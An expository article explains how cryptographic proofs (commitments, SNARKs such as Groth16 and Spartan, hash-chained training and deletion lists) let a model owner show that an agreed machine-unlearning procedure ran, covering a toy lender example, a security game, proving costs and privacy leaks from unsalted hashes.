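# Cryptographic proofs that a machine-unlearning procedure was executed

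## Machine unlearning and cryptographic proofs of computation

Machine unlearning changes a trained machine-learning model so that specified training records no longer influence it. Model owners use it when people withdraw consent, when records are wrong or out of date, or when a privacy law requires them to erase personal data. A cryptographic proof of unlearning is data that lets the owner convince an outsider that an agreed unlearning procedure ran on a particular model and dataset, without revealing either.

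Suppose a lender has trained a credit-scoring model on its customers' repayment histories, and a former customer asks it to delete her record. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives her a right to erasure, but deleting the row from the lender's database is not enough, because the model's weights may still carry traces of it. *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) describes how an attacker who works out that someone's record helped to train a bankruptcy-risk model may thereby learn that person's bankruptcy history. The lender replies that it has removed her record from the model too. She has only its word for this, because it will not show her the weights, which are its trade secret, or the training data, which consists of other people's financial information.

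The lender has reasons to cheat. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues, 2022), which gave the problem its first cryptographic definition, points out that unlearning takes computing time and can make the model worse. Inspecting the weights would not prove that the lender had unlearned the data, since different datasets can yield the same weights. Some researchers plant backdoor triggers or other marked examples in the data before training and later test whether the model still responds to them. Eisenhofer and colleagues object that such tests are probabilistic and that there is no theory of when they work.

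Cryptographic proofs establish whether the agreed procedure ran, but not whether the model still bears traces of the record. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) calls this process-bound evidence, as opposed to audits that examine a finished model through its outputs. Trusted hardware can also verify a run by signing a statement of which program it executed, and an auditor can do so by repeating the run on the original data.

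### Three ways to remove a record

Most of the models in question learn by stochastic gradient descent. The trainer starts from random weights, measures the error (the loss) on a record or a small batch of records, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. If each batch holds one record, the final weights are the initial ones plus the sum of all the shifts:

$$\theta_m = \theta_{\text{initial}} + \sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{d \in D} \Delta_{e,d}, \qquad \Delta_{e,d} = -\eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(d_x), d_y)$$

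Here $D$ is the dataset, $E$ the number of passes through it, $\eta$ the learning rate, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss, and $d_x$ and $d_y$ the input and label of record $d$. The three basic types of unlearning differ in how they deal with the shifts that came from the deleted record $d^*$.

Retraining starts again without it:

$$\theta_{m'} = \theta_{\text{initial}} + \sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{d \in D\setminus\{d^*\}} \Delta_{e,d}$$

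The notation hides most of the work. Each shift depends on the weights at the moment of computing it, so the trainer has to calculate every one of them afresh. Someone who keeps the old values and merely leaves out the terms for $d^*$ is doing something else, namely amnesiac unlearning, the method of Graves and colleagues:

$$\theta_{m'} = \theta_m - \sum_{e=1}^{E} \Delta_{e,d^*}$$

This takes one subtraction, but the trainer must store the updates during training. In the original version, the trainer stores them by batch and subtracts the updates from every batch that contained the deleted record, which also removes what the other records in those batches contributed. Graves and colleagues found that the model still performs well if few batches are affected and needs some further training if many are.

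Optimization-based unlearning requires no stored updates. It runs training backwards on the deleted record, raising the loss where training lowered it, for $\hat{E}$ passes at a rate $\hat{\eta}$:

$$\theta_{m'} = \theta_m + \hat{\eta}\sum_{e=1}^{\hat{E}} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(d^*_x), d^*_y)$$

with the gradient taken at the current weights in each pass.

A toy model with a single weight shows how much the results of these methods can differ. Let the weight start at 0, let the loss on a record of value $y$ be $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$, and let the learning rate be 0.5, so that every update moves the weight halfway towards the record. One pass over the values 4, 8 and 2 takes the weight to 2, then 5, then 3.5. Suppose the 8 is then deleted. Retraining on 4 and 2 gives 2. Amnesiac unlearning subtracts the stored update of +3 and gives 0.5. This differs from retraining because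 the last update, from 5 towards 2, depended partly on the 8 and has not been removed; Graves and colleagues make the same point with three batches. Raising the loss on the 8 at rate 0.5 gives 1.25 after one step and −2.125 after two, with each step longer than the last.

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, applied the method to language models by maximizing the usual training loss on the text to be forgotten. On GPT-Neo models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, they reported that a few updates were enough and did little damage to general ability in the larger models. They counted a text as forgotten once the model reproduced it no better than text it had never seen. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that the loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct word, has no upper limit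 as $p$ approaches zero. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) used the method without a term to preserve performance on the retained data, and found that the model degenerated into noise and that performance on those data broke down within tens of steps. The number of steps probably explains much of the disagreement. Variants such as gradient difference add a term that holds performance on the retained data steady. Even when the method avoids this breakdown, it does not reverse the original training step by step, because, as *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) observes, the effect of a record depends on the path that training took.

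Retraining is the standard example of exact unlearning, though *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts as exact any method that aims at the same distribution of outcomes as retraining, whether or not it repeats the original algorithm. Amnesiac and optimization-based unlearning are approximate methods, which use less computation to imitate the result of retraining. Some approximate methods come with a theorem that bounds the distance between their result and a retrained model, and the literature calls these methods certified. The theorem describes the algorithm and gives the customer no evidence that the lender ran it. A cryptographic proof can provide that evidence, but it doesn't show how good the algorithm is. In the toy model, a lender could prove that it had performed amnesiac unlearning, and the weight would still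 be 0.5 rather than 2.

### Commitments, provers and verifiers

The lender has to commit to a dataset and a set of weights before anyone can check what it did with them. The basic tool is a collision-resistant hash function, which compresses an input into a short string so that nobody with limited computing power can find two inputs with the same string. If the lender changes a single repayment in its dataset, the hash changes.

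A commitment is a short value of this kind that fixes some data without revealing it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) describes commitments as binding and hiding. Binding means that the lender cannot publish a commitment to its training data and later open it to a different dataset. Hiding means that a competitor who reads the commitment learns nothing about the customers or the weights. A bare hash is binding but hides only data that is hard to guess. If a record could take just a few thousand values, anyone could hash them all and look for a match.

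The lender is the prover, who runs the computation and produces the proof. The customer is the verifier, who checks the proof, though an auditor or regulator could do this for her. The statement is the public claim, for instance that applying the agreed unlearning procedure to the weights behind the old commitment produces the weights behind the new one. The witness is all the private data that makes the statement true, which here includes the training records, both sets of weights and all intermediate values.

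A SNARK, or succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge, consists of three algorithms. One generates public parameters for the kind of statement at issue, one takes the statement and witness and produces a proof, and one takes the statement and proof and returns accept or reject. *ZK-APEX* (2025), which deals with unlearning on personal devices, describes SNARKs with zero knowledge as a natural route to verifiable unlearning. The properties that make them suitable are these:

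- Completeness: if the lender did run the procedure, its proof passes the customer's check.
- Soundness: if it did not, no prover with limited computing power can get the claim accepted, except with negligible probability. (Cryptographers say "argument" and not "proof" when the guarantee holds only against such limited provers. Common usage, followed here, says "proof" for both.)
- Knowledge soundness: the lender must actually hold a witness. Since hashing compresses, some dataset that matches a given hash will almost always exist, and a claim of mere existence would be worth little to the customer. She needs to know that the lender has that dataset in hand.
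- Zero knowledge: the proof tells the customer that the statement is true and nothing else about the weights or about other borrowers.
- Succinctness: the proof is short and takes little work to check, so that she can do it on a laptop although the training took a server.

Non-interactive means that the lender makes the proof once, without exchanging messages with anybody, and every customer and regulator can check the same one.

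A proof system is zero-knowledge if a simulator, given the statement and a special secret but no witness, can produce proofs with the same probability distribution as real ones. Anything the customer could extract from a real proof, she could therefore also extract from a simulated one, which the simulator produced without access to the data.

### From a computation to constraints

Somebody has to rewrite a Python program as an arithmetic circuit before a proof system can take it as input. An arithmetic circuit is a network of additions and multiplications in a finite field, which here means whole numbers with arithmetic modulo a large prime. Each equation in the rewritten computation is called a constraint.

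Suppose the lender wants to show that a secret weight multiplied by a secret input gives 15. One constraint does it:

$$a_i \cdot a_j = a_k$$

with $a_k = 15$ public and $a_i = 3$, $a_j = 5$ in the witness. The verifier learns that the lender knows two factors of 15 in the field, and not which. The widely used format called R1CS (rank-1 constraint system) collects many such equations. It lists all values in one vector $z$, containing the public values, the constant 1 and the witness, and demands

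$$(A z) \circ (B z) = C z$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. Each row of the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ is one constraint. In the example, with $z = (15, 1, 3, 5)$, the row of $A$ picks out the 3, the row of $B$ the 5 and the row of $C$ the 15. The rows can also pick out weighted sums, so additions cost nothing extra, and multiplications are what one counts.

Training can be written as constraints of this kind. For a linear model with one weight $w$, one record $(x, y)$ and squared loss, an update takes two constraints: $w \cdot x = p$ for the prediction, and $(p - y) \cdot \eta x = w - w'$ for the step to the new weight $w'$. Real circuits are far larger. They have no loops, so a circuit for three passes through the data must contain every update from all three passes separately. They need whole numbers, whereas training uses fractions, and they must include the hashing that ties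 the private records to the public commitment. Eisenhofer and colleagues therefore used Poseidon, a hash function built from field arithmetic, because standard hash functions such as SHA work on individual bits and require many more constraints. Other techniques for large models include sumcheck protocols and lookup arguments.

The circuit is public because the customer must know what computation the lender proved. As Balan and colleagues stress, zero knowledge therefore protects the weights and the data but not the model's architecture or the training method. If the architecture is also a trade secret, they suggest that a regulator could check the proofs in private and issue a certificate.

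### Groth16 and Spartan

Proof systems differ in how much work they require of the prover and the verifier. Groth (2016), in *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments*, presented the system now called Groth16. Its proofs consist of three elements of an elliptic-curve group, however large the circuit. The verifier checks a single equation with three pairings, which are operations that allow a test on products of hidden numbers.

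However, these proofs require a trusted setup. For each circuit, someone must draw several random numbers, compute the public parameters from them and then destroy the numbers. These numbers are the trapdoor that the simulator uses in the argument for zero knowledge. Anyone who keeps them can run the simulator on a false statement and obtain a proof that passes verification. A lender that ran its own setup and kept the trapdoor could therefore "prove" deletions it never carried out. Changing the circuit, for example to support a new architecture, requires a new setup.

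*Spartan* (Setty, 2020) avoids the trapdoor. In its main version, anyone can generate the parameters from public randomness, and security depends on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms. The proofs are longer, and the verifier must first read the whole circuit, but only once for all proofs about that circuit.

| | Groth16 | Spartan (discrete-logarithm version) |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Secret trapdoor, new for each circuit | Public, no trapdoor |
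| Proof size, for a circuit of size $n$ | Constant: 3 group elements | Grows as $\sqrt{n}$ |
| Verifier's work | 3 pairings, plus work proportional to the public inputs | Grows as $\sqrt{n}$, after one pass over the circuit |
| Prover's work | Grows as $n \log n$ | Grows as $n$ |

The trusted setup is awkward for unlearning, since customers need the proof because they do not trust the lender. An independent body could carry out the setup, and very short proofs would then suit a lender with a million customers to convince. Eisenhofer and colleagues chose Spartan because it needs no trusted setup. They mainly ran a variant that reduces the prover's work but makes the verifier's work grow in proportion to the circuit, which gives up part of the succinctness in the textbook definition.

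### Outputs, training runs and unlearning runs

What the customer learns depends on which computation the circuit encodes. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts 27 studies into verifiable training, testing and inference, while Balan and colleagues treat unlearning as a separate stage.

A proof about an output shows that a committed model $f_\theta$ returned $\hat{y}$ on the input $x$. The constraint is $f_\theta(x) - \hat{y} = 0$, with $\theta$ in the witness. A loan applicant could use such a proof to check that her score came from the model the lender committed to. Applied to a whole test set, the same technique gives an outcome proof, for instance that the model classifies 90% of the cases correctly. Neither proof shows where the weights came from.

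A proof of training supplies that. It shows that the committed weights result from running a stated algorithm on a committed dataset.

A proof of unlearning shows that a committed model resulted from applying a stated unlearning algorithm to stated or committed deletions. If the algorithm is retraining, this is a second proof of training, on the smaller dataset, which is how *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes the basic approach. Amnesiac and optimization-based unlearning start from the old weights, so a proof of the update alone is weak. A lender could invent its "stored updates", subtract them, and prove the subtraction. Eisenhofer and colleagues therefore also require a proof that the old model came from training on the data in question, unless the customer trusts the original training.

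The commitments link these proofs. If a proof of unlearning and a later proof about an output use the same commitment to the model's weights, the customer knows that the model now scoring her is the updated one. Balan and colleagues found that few systems link proofs this way, partly because training and inference systems often convert fractions to whole numbers differently.

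## What a proof of unlearning states

Suppose the lender deletes the former customer's record, sends her a valid proof, and trains on the record again a week later. Her proof is still correct, because it concerns one update to one model, but the lender now scores applicants with a different model. Eisenhofer and colleagues designed their framework to prevent this. They first posted it in 2022 and published the final version in April 2025 at the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). An earlier version covered only exact unlearning and used Groth16 and tree-shaped hashes called Merkle trees. The published version covers all three types of unlearning and uses Spartan and simpler hash chains.

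Three simpler designs fail, which motivates the framework. In the first, the lender gives the customer its weights and whole dataset, and the customer retrains the model to see whether the weights match. This exposes the lender's secrets, and inspecting weights cannot establish whether the record was unlearned. In the second, the lender proves only the unlearning run, which does not show how the old weights were produced. In the third, the lender also proves every training run, but it can still prove the deletion in one iteration, then put the record back in the next and give a valid proof of that training.

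The customer therefore needs a connected history of the model that starts before the first record went in and has no step that can bring back a deleted record. In this framework, a proof of unlearning covers one step of that history.

### The agreed functions

The lender and its customers first agree on three functions, which Eisenhofer and colleagues call admissible functions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
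(st_0, m_0) &= f_I(pp) && \text{initialization}\\
(st_i, m_i) &= f_T(st_{i-1}, D_i^+) && \text{training}\\
(st_i, m_i) &= f_U(st_{i-1}, U_i^+) && \text{unlearning}
\end{aligned}
$$

The initialization function $f_I$ takes public hyperparameters $pp$ and returns the starting weights $m_0$ and a starting state $st_0$. The training function $f_T$ takes the previous state and a set $D_i^+$ of new records, and the unlearning function $f_U$ takes the previous state and a set $U_i^+$ of records to delete. The state is what the functions carry over from one iteration to the next. For retraining, it contains the training dataset. For amnesiac unlearning, it contains the current weights and every update stored during training. Optimization-based unlearning needs only the final weights from the training run.

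All three functions are deterministic. Any random choices in training come from a pseudorandom generator whose seed is one of the hyperparameters, so the same inputs always give the same weights. These definitions don't require gradient descent on the full dataset, and the experiments used stochastic gradient descent with one record per batch, although *zkUnlearner* describes the framework as limited to the full-dataset method.

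The definitions also don't specify what $f_U$ achieves. The security theorem holds for every choice of the three functions, including an $f_U$ that returns the old weights unchanged. Eisenhofer and colleagues let the parties choose functions that suit the application. They compare this to TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, in which the browser and server first agree on a set of ciphers and the security of the connection depends on that choice.

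Before training, the lender attaches a unique user identifier $u$ to each data point $d$. A record is the pair $(u, d)$, so two customers with identical repayment histories have different records. The lender collects requests to add or delete records and handles them in batches. Each iteration is either a training iteration or an unlearning iteration.

### Two lists and four hashes

The lender keeps two ordered lists of hashes: a training list of the records now in the dataset, and a deletion list of every record it has ever deleted. At the end of iteration $i$ it publishes a commitment with four parts,

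$$com_i = (h_{st,i},\; h_{m,i},\; h_{D,i},\; h_{U,i}),$$

which are the hashes of the state, the weights, the training list and the deletion list.

Each list has a single hash because the lender hashes it as a chain. It starts from a fixed public value $s$ and repeatedly hashes the running result together with the next entry. A list with the entries $h_1, h_2, h_3$ gives

$$\mathrm{Hash}(\mathrm{Hash}(\mathrm{Hash}(s, h_1), h_2), h_3).$$

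Each entry is also a hash, computed from one record's identifier, features and label. Appending an entry to a chain takes one more hash and requires only the old result, so proving that a new list equals the old one with something appended takes little computation. Removing an entry from the middle requires recomputing the chain.

Three circuits encode the rules for moving from one commitment to the next. $C_I$ covers initialization, $C_T$ training and $C_U$ unlearning.

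| | $C_I$ | $C_T$ | $C_U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training list | Empty | Old list with the new records appended | Old list without the deleted records |
| Deletion list | Empty | Unchanged, and without any of the new records | Old list with the deleted records appended |
| State and weights | Match the published hashes | Result of $f_T$ on the old state and the new records | Result of $f_U$ on the old state and the deleted records |

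Written out, a proof of unlearning states that the lender knows an old state $st_{i-1}$, an old training list $H_D$ and a set of records $U^+$, with hashes $H_{U^+}$, that satisfy all of the following:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&h_{st,i-1} = \mathrm{HashState}(st_{i-1}), \qquad h_{D,i-1} = \mathrm{HashData}(H_D)\\
&h_{D,i} = \mathrm{HashData}(H_D \setminus H_{U^+}), \qquad h_{U,i} = \mathrm{Append}(h_{U,i-1}, H_{U^+})\\
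&(st_i, m_i) = f_U(st_{i-1}, U^+)\\
&h_{st,i} = \mathrm{HashState}(st_i), \qquad h_{m,i} = \mathrm{HashModel}(m_i)
\end{aligned}
$$

The hashes on the left are public, and everything else that concerns the data or the model is in the witness. The first line requires the lender to use the state and training list it committed to last time. Without it, the lender could run $f_U$ on some other model. The second line moves the records from one list to the other, and the rest ties the new commitment to the output of the unlearning algorithm.

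This statement does not identify the records that the lender deleted, so the former customer needs a further proof about her own record, called the proof of non-membership. The lender shows that her record is on the deletion list. The circuits never let a record be on both the deletion list and the training list, so her record is not in the training data. Showing directly that her record is missing from the training list would require the lender to account for that whole list. As *zkUnlearner* explains, using the deletion list takes less computation because it is normally much shorter.

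Eisenhofer and colleagues describe the initial proof as showing that the lender ran $f_I$, but the circuit $C_I$, as printed, never calls that function. It only compares hashes and confirms that both lists are empty, so taken literally it would allow the lender to start from a state that already contained someone's data. The function and its hyperparameters are public, so the customer could detect this by running $f_I$ herself and comparing the hashes of the result with the initial commitment.

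### An example with three records

The toy model shows how the lists work. Its single weight moves halfway towards each record in turn. Three customers contribute the records $a$, $b$ and $c$, with the values 4, 8 and 2 as before, and the parties have agreed to unlearn by retraining.

| Iteration | Lender's action | Training list | Deletion list | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Initialize | empty | empty | 0 | accepted |
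| 1 | Train on $a$, $b$, $c$ | $h_a, h_b, h_c$ | empty | 3.5 | accepted |
| 2 | Delete $b$ and retrain | $h_a, h_c$ | $h_b$ | 2 | accepted |
| 3 | Add $b$ again | $h_a, h_c, h_b$ | $h_b$ | 5 | rejected |

At the start, both lists have the hash $s$. In iteration 1 the lender supplies the empty deletion list, and $C_T$ checks that it hashes to $s$ and contains none of the three new records. The circuit appends $h_a$, $h_b$ and $h_c$ to the training chain and compares the result with the published $h_{D,1}$. It also checks that the deletion list's hash has not changed, and runs the training function to confirm that the committed weight is 3.5.

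In iteration 2, the lender supplies the training list and the record $b$. $C_U$ removes $h_b$ from the list, recomputes the chain over $h_a$ and $h_c$, and appends $h_b$ to the deletion chain, whose new hash is $h_{U,2} = \mathrm{Hash}(s, h_b)$. It then retrains on 4 and 2, which gives a weight of 2. If the parties had agreed on amnesiac unlearning, the lists and their hashes would be the same, but the weight would be 0.5.

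The customer who contributed $b$ receives a proof of non-membership, which consists of the chain's value just before her entry, followed by any later entries. Here the proof is just $s$, because no entries follow hers. She hashes her own record to get $h_b$, computes $\mathrm{Hash}(s, h_b)$ and compares the result with the $h_{U,2}$ in the commitment. If the lender later deleted $c$ too, the proof for $b$ against the new commitment would be the pair $s, h_c$, and she would compute one more hash. The proof grows in proportion to the number of later entries, which *zkUnlearner* criticizes as too inefficient for long deletion lists.

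Suppose the lender wants to add $b$ back in iteration 3. To prove a training step, it must supply a deletion list that hashes to $h_{U,2}$. The true list contains $h_b$, so $C_T$ rejects $b$. An empty list would avoid the overlap, but its hash is $s$, not $h_{U,2}$. The lender cannot publish a shorter deletion list either, because a training step must leave the list's hash unchanged and an unlearning step can only append to the list. It also cannot add $b$ during an unlearning step, because $C_U$ computes the new training list by removing entries from the old one. The remaining options are to find two records with the same hash or to forge a SNARK.

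The same rule applies to a customer who changes her mind. Eisenhofer and colleagues say at the outset that the lender must not reintroduce deleted data unless the user explicitly asks for it, but the circuits don't include this exception, so deletion is permanent. The customer could resubmit her data under a new identifier, which would change the hash, but a dishonest lender could do the same.

### The security game

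Cryptographers often define security by a game, in which an adversary tries to bring about the event that a protocol should prevent. Here the adversary $\mathcal{A}$ plays the lender. It wins if it deletes a record, proves the deletion and later has the record in its training data again, with every proof along the way passing verification. The lines of the game, with the numbering of Eisenhofer and colleagues, are as follows (02 and 05 are comments):

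- 00: The game generates the public parameters.
- 01: The adversary outputs a complete public history, with a commitment and a proof for each iteration from 0 to $\ell$ and a label for each update as training or unlearning. It also names a record $(u,d)$, an iteration $k$ in which it deleted that record, and a proof of non-membership. A second algorithm, the extractor $\mathcal{E}$, outputs the datasets $D_0, \dots, D_\ell$ behind the commitments.
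- 03: The game works out which records disappeared in iteration $k$, namely $U_k^+ = D_{k-1} \setminus D_k$.
- 04: It splits every commitment into a part for the model and a part for the data.
- 06: Each extracted dataset must match the data part of its commitment.
- 07: The proof of initialization must pass.
- 08: So must the proof for every training iteration.
- 09: So must the proof for every unlearning iteration.
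- 10: The proof of non-membership for $(u,d)$ must pass against the commitment from iteration $k$.
- 11: The record $(u,d)$ must be among those that disappeared in iteration $k$.
- 12: The record must be in the final dataset $D_\ell$, and iteration $k$ must come before iteration $\ell$.
- 13: If all these conditions hold, the game returns 1 and the adversary wins.
- 14: Otherwise it returns 0.

A protocol is unlearning-secure if for every efficient adversary there is an extractor such that

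$$\Pr[\mathrm{GameUnlearn} \Rightarrow 1] \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda),$$

where the right-hand side is a probability that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in the security parameter $\lambda$.

The game includes an extractor because the adversary publishes only hashes and proofs, which are not enough to determine whether a record was in the final dataset. The extractor runs on the same inputs and random choices as the adversary, and the SNARK's knowledge soundness lets it recover the datasets the adversary used. The adversary may also have outside information, provided it is benign, which excludes, for example, an obfuscated program that might defeat extraction. The adversary chooses all the records, so the definition also covers a lender colluding with some of its customers.

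Eisenhofer and colleagues prove that their protocol is secure if the SNARK is secure and the hash function is collision-resistant. A valid proof of non-membership means that the record is on the deletion list in iteration $k$. Training steps leave the list alone and unlearning steps only add to it, so the record is still there in iteration $\ell$. The circuits also guarantee that the training list and deletion list have no entry in common. The record therefore cannot be in $D_\ell$, so the adversary can win only by forging a SNARK proof or finding a hash collision.

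Lines 11 and 12 determine whether the adversary has cheated by checking only the records in datasets, not the weights or the model's behavior. The circuits force the lender to compute the weights with $f_T$ and $f_U$, and the security proof uses this in an intermediate step, but the adversary does not win just because the model still reproduces the deleted record. If the parties agreed on a function that changes nothing, even keeping the old weight of 3.5 would count as securely unlearning $b$.

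A game about the model's behaviour looks quite different. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, randomly split a dataset into records to retain, records to forget and an equal number of test records that the model never sees. Someone trains on the retained and forgotten records and then runs the unlearning algorithm. The adversary receives the resulting model and samples that come either all from the forgotten records or all from the test records, and must guess which. Its advantage is

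$$\mathrm{Adv} = \Big|\, \Pr[\mathcal{A} \text{ answers } 1 \mid \text{forgotten}] - \Pr[\mathcal{A} \text{ answers } 1 \mid \text{test}] \,\Big|,$$

with both probabilities averaged over all possible splits. An algorithm's unlearning quality is 1 minus the largest advantage that any efficient adversary can achieve. Retraining always gets the full score of 1, because a retrained model has seen neither the forgotten nor the test records and a bias towards particular records cancels out over the splits. This game could expose an $f_U$ that changed nothing. On the other hand, Tu and colleagues take it for granted that the provider runs the algorithm under evaluation, which is the very thing the lender's customer doubts. The game could help the parties to choose $f_U$, and the cryptographic proof could then show that the lender used it.

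*Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) sets an even stricter standard. After a deletion, the company's memory and its communication with others should be distributed exactly or almost exactly as if the person had never supplied the data. By that standard the deletion list is a trace, since $h_b$ would not be on it if the customer had never dealt with the lender. Garg and colleagues wrote their definition for honest companies that want to know whether they are deleting data properly. They do not try to convince a suspicious customer, and remark that proving deletion is impossible in general because a company can always keep a secret copy.

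### Who checks the proofs

Only the customer who asked for a deletion needs the proof of non-membership, and she can check it by computing a few hashes. On its own, it shows only that her record is on the deletion list. To conclude anything about the training data, somebody must also verify the SNARK proofs for the initialization and for every update, including those after the deletion, since a later training step could add the record back.

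In the basic protocol, all users verify every update, even when they have added and deleted nothing. Balan and colleagues consider this impractical in many real systems, and a former customer seems unlikely to check her old lender's proofs every month. Eisenhofer and colleagues answer that she can stop once she has confirmed her deletion, provided that an honest majority of users continues to verify. They add that users would need a way to report invalid proofs and have the lender penalized. Such a mechanism may matter more than the number of honest verifiers, because anyone can rerun the check on a disputed proof. It is also more important that all users see the same sequence of commitments. The security game includes only one sequence, so it does not cover a lender that could show different sequences to different people.

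An auditor can take over most of the work by verifying the training and unlearning updates once and passing the results on to all users. The former customer then only has to check her own hash path against the audited commitment. The auditor needs only the commitments and proofs, not the data or the weights, but users must trust it not to collude with the lender. Eisenhofer and colleagues suggest another cloud provider with no incentive to collude, or several auditors who verify independently. As a precedent, they cite Meta's announcement that a third party would help verify WhatsApp users' encryption keys, so that people need not rely on scanning each other's codes. Balan and colleagues would give the role to regulators or other trusted third parties.

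In a biomedical study that collects its data once and afterwards only removes records, the researchers would have to prove training only once, and if the participants trust the initial training, proofs of unlearning may suffice. The lender could also add a proof that it securely erased the record, after which the customer would no longer have to worry about later updates. But secure erasure is itself a difficult problem, and because of the impossibility noted by Garg and colleagues, it needs extra assumptions, such as a limit on the lender's storage.

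### What the proofs cost

Eisenhofer and colleagues implemented the circuits for all three types of unlearning and ran them on a server with two Intel Xeon Gold 5320 processors and 256 GB of memory. In the main experiment, they trained a linear regression on 100 synthetic records with 10 features each, making three passes (epochs) through the data with one record per batch, or 300 updates in all. They then deleted 10 records. Optimization-based unlearning made three passes over those 10.

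| | Retraining | Amnesiac | Optimization-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proof of training** | | | |
| Constraints | 8,056,887 | 8,130,535 | 7,980,878 |
| Proving | 4 min 32 s | 4 min 32 s | 4 min 31 s |
| Verification | 1 min 36 s | 1 min 37 s | 1 min 35 s |
| **Proof of unlearning** | | | |
| Constraints | 8,102,288 | 616,005 | 919,456 |
| Proving | 4 min 58 s | 2 min 18 s | 53 s |
| Verification | 1 min 48 s | 49 s | 20 s |
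| **Proof of non-membership** | | | |
| Proving and verification | under 1 s each | under 1 s each | under 1 s each |

The proofs of training require nearly the same amount of computation in all three columns, because the lender trains the same way whichever unlearning method it will use later. Collecting the updates for amnesiac unlearning adds about 1% to the circuit. In total, the circuit has about 27,000 constraints per update, including hashing, for a model with about ten weights.

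The proofs of unlearning differ much more. Retraining on the remaining 90 records takes 270 updates, while optimization-based unlearning takes 30. The optimization-based circuit is about a ninth the size, and proving takes 53 seconds instead of about five minutes. Before proving anything, the lender must also compile the program into constraints, which took from 17 seconds for the optimization-based method to almost 49 minutes for retraining.

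Amnesiac unlearning has the smallest circuit of the three, with a third fewer constraints than optimization-based unlearning, but its proof takes more than twice as long. Subtracting the updates is trivial, but the lender must also prove that it used the ones it stored during training. $C_U$ therefore has to hash the saved state, which contains the updates from all 300 training steps, and compare the result with the earlier commitment. Optimization-based unlearning computes new updates, so it has no stored ones to authenticate.

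Hashing takes longer to prove than the constraint count suggests. Weighted sums add non-zero entries to the matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ without adding constraints. Spartan's prover has to process these entries, and the Poseidon hash function uses many weighted sums to mix its internal values. The amnesiac circuit has 12,248,390 non-zero entries, about 20 per constraint, while the optimization-based circuit has 7,660,455, about 8 per constraint. Eisenhofer and colleagues attribute the difference in proving speed to these entries. They probably don't explain all of it, since the amnesiac circuit has 1.6 times as many entries but takes 2.6 times as long to prove.

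Verification in these experiments takes roughly a third as long as proving, a lot of computation for a customer with a laptop, because they use the less succinct Spartan variant. With the fully succinct one, checking a proof of training takes less than a second, but proving takes about 34 minutes instead of four and a half, and the verifier needs about eight minutes of preprocessing for each circuit. Someone who checks every update would make up the preprocessing time after about six proofs of training, if the circuit stayed the same. *zkUnlearner* objects that the circuit changes, because removing records changes its inputs.

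To test how the resources needed for a proof depend on the model, Eisenhofer and colleagues proved the training of larger models, again with 100 records and three epochs. The neural networks had one hidden layer with two or four neurons. A cubic polynomial replaced their sigmoid activation function, which involves an exponential that is hard to compute in a circuit.

| Model | Constraints | Proving | Verification |
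|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 8,056,887 | 4 min 33 s | 1 min 36 s |
| Logistic regression | 9,048,909 | 5 min 8 s | 1 min 45 s |
| Neural network, 2 hidden neurons | 21,867,010 | 9 min 50 s | 3 min 34 s |
| Neural network, 4 hidden neurons | 42,030,731 | 24 min 16 s | 6 min 42 s |

The larger network has about 50 weights. Doubling the number of hidden neurons nearly doubled the number of constraints and made proving take two and a half times as long. These measurements are for proofs of training only. Unlearning by retraining would need a circuit of similar size, as it did for linear regression, but there are no measurements of how much the approximate methods would save on a neural network.

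The last experiment used seven small datasets from PMLB, a public collection of benchmarks, again with linear regression and three epochs. The models classified between 73% and 92% of the test cases correctly. The smallest dataset, on credit scores, has 100 records with 6 features, and its proof of training took 2 minutes 22 seconds to produce and 47 seconds to verify. The largest, Monk3, has 554 records with 6 features, and its proof took 13 minutes 36 seconds to produce and 4 minutes 32 seconds to verify. Across all seven, the time grew in proportion to the number of records times the number of features, with proving taking roughly a quarter of a second per value. At that rate, a lender with 100,000 customers and six features for each would need about 40 hours to prove that it had trained a linear model, if its server had enough memory. It would need about as long again each time it retrained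 to carry out a batch of deletions.

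## Hiding which records were deleted

The former customer may not want the lender's other customers or its competitors to know she had her record deleted. A proof of unlearning could reveal four things: the training data, the weights, which records the lender deleted, and how many. A protocol can only limit what others learn from the commitments and proofs. The lender knows all four things because it trains the model, and according to *zkUnlearner*, no protocol can stop it from secretly passing the data on.

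### What the hashes reveal

A bare hash protects a record only if nobody can guess the record. *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous* (FTC, 2024), a post by staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, warns companies about this. There are at most a billion nine-digit Social Security numbers, so a computer can find the one behind a given hash within seconds by trying them all. The FTC accused BetterHelp, an online counselling service, of sending Facebook its users' hashed email addresses even though it knew that Facebook would undo the hashing. Facebook allegedly learned this way who was seeking counselling.

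Loan records can be just as easy to guess. Eisenhofer and colleagues' design hashes a record's identifier, features and label without adding a random value. Suppose the identifier is the customer's account number, and the record also contains her age, one of ten income bands, a count of late payments from 0 to 19, whether she owns her home and whether she repaid. With 80 possible ages, there are 80 × 10 × 20 × 2 × 2 = 64,000 possible records for each account number. If the lender published its deletion list, a neighbour who had seen her account number on a letter could hash all 64,000 and look for a match. If he found one, he would know that she had been a customer, that she had asked for deletion, and how she had repaid her loan.

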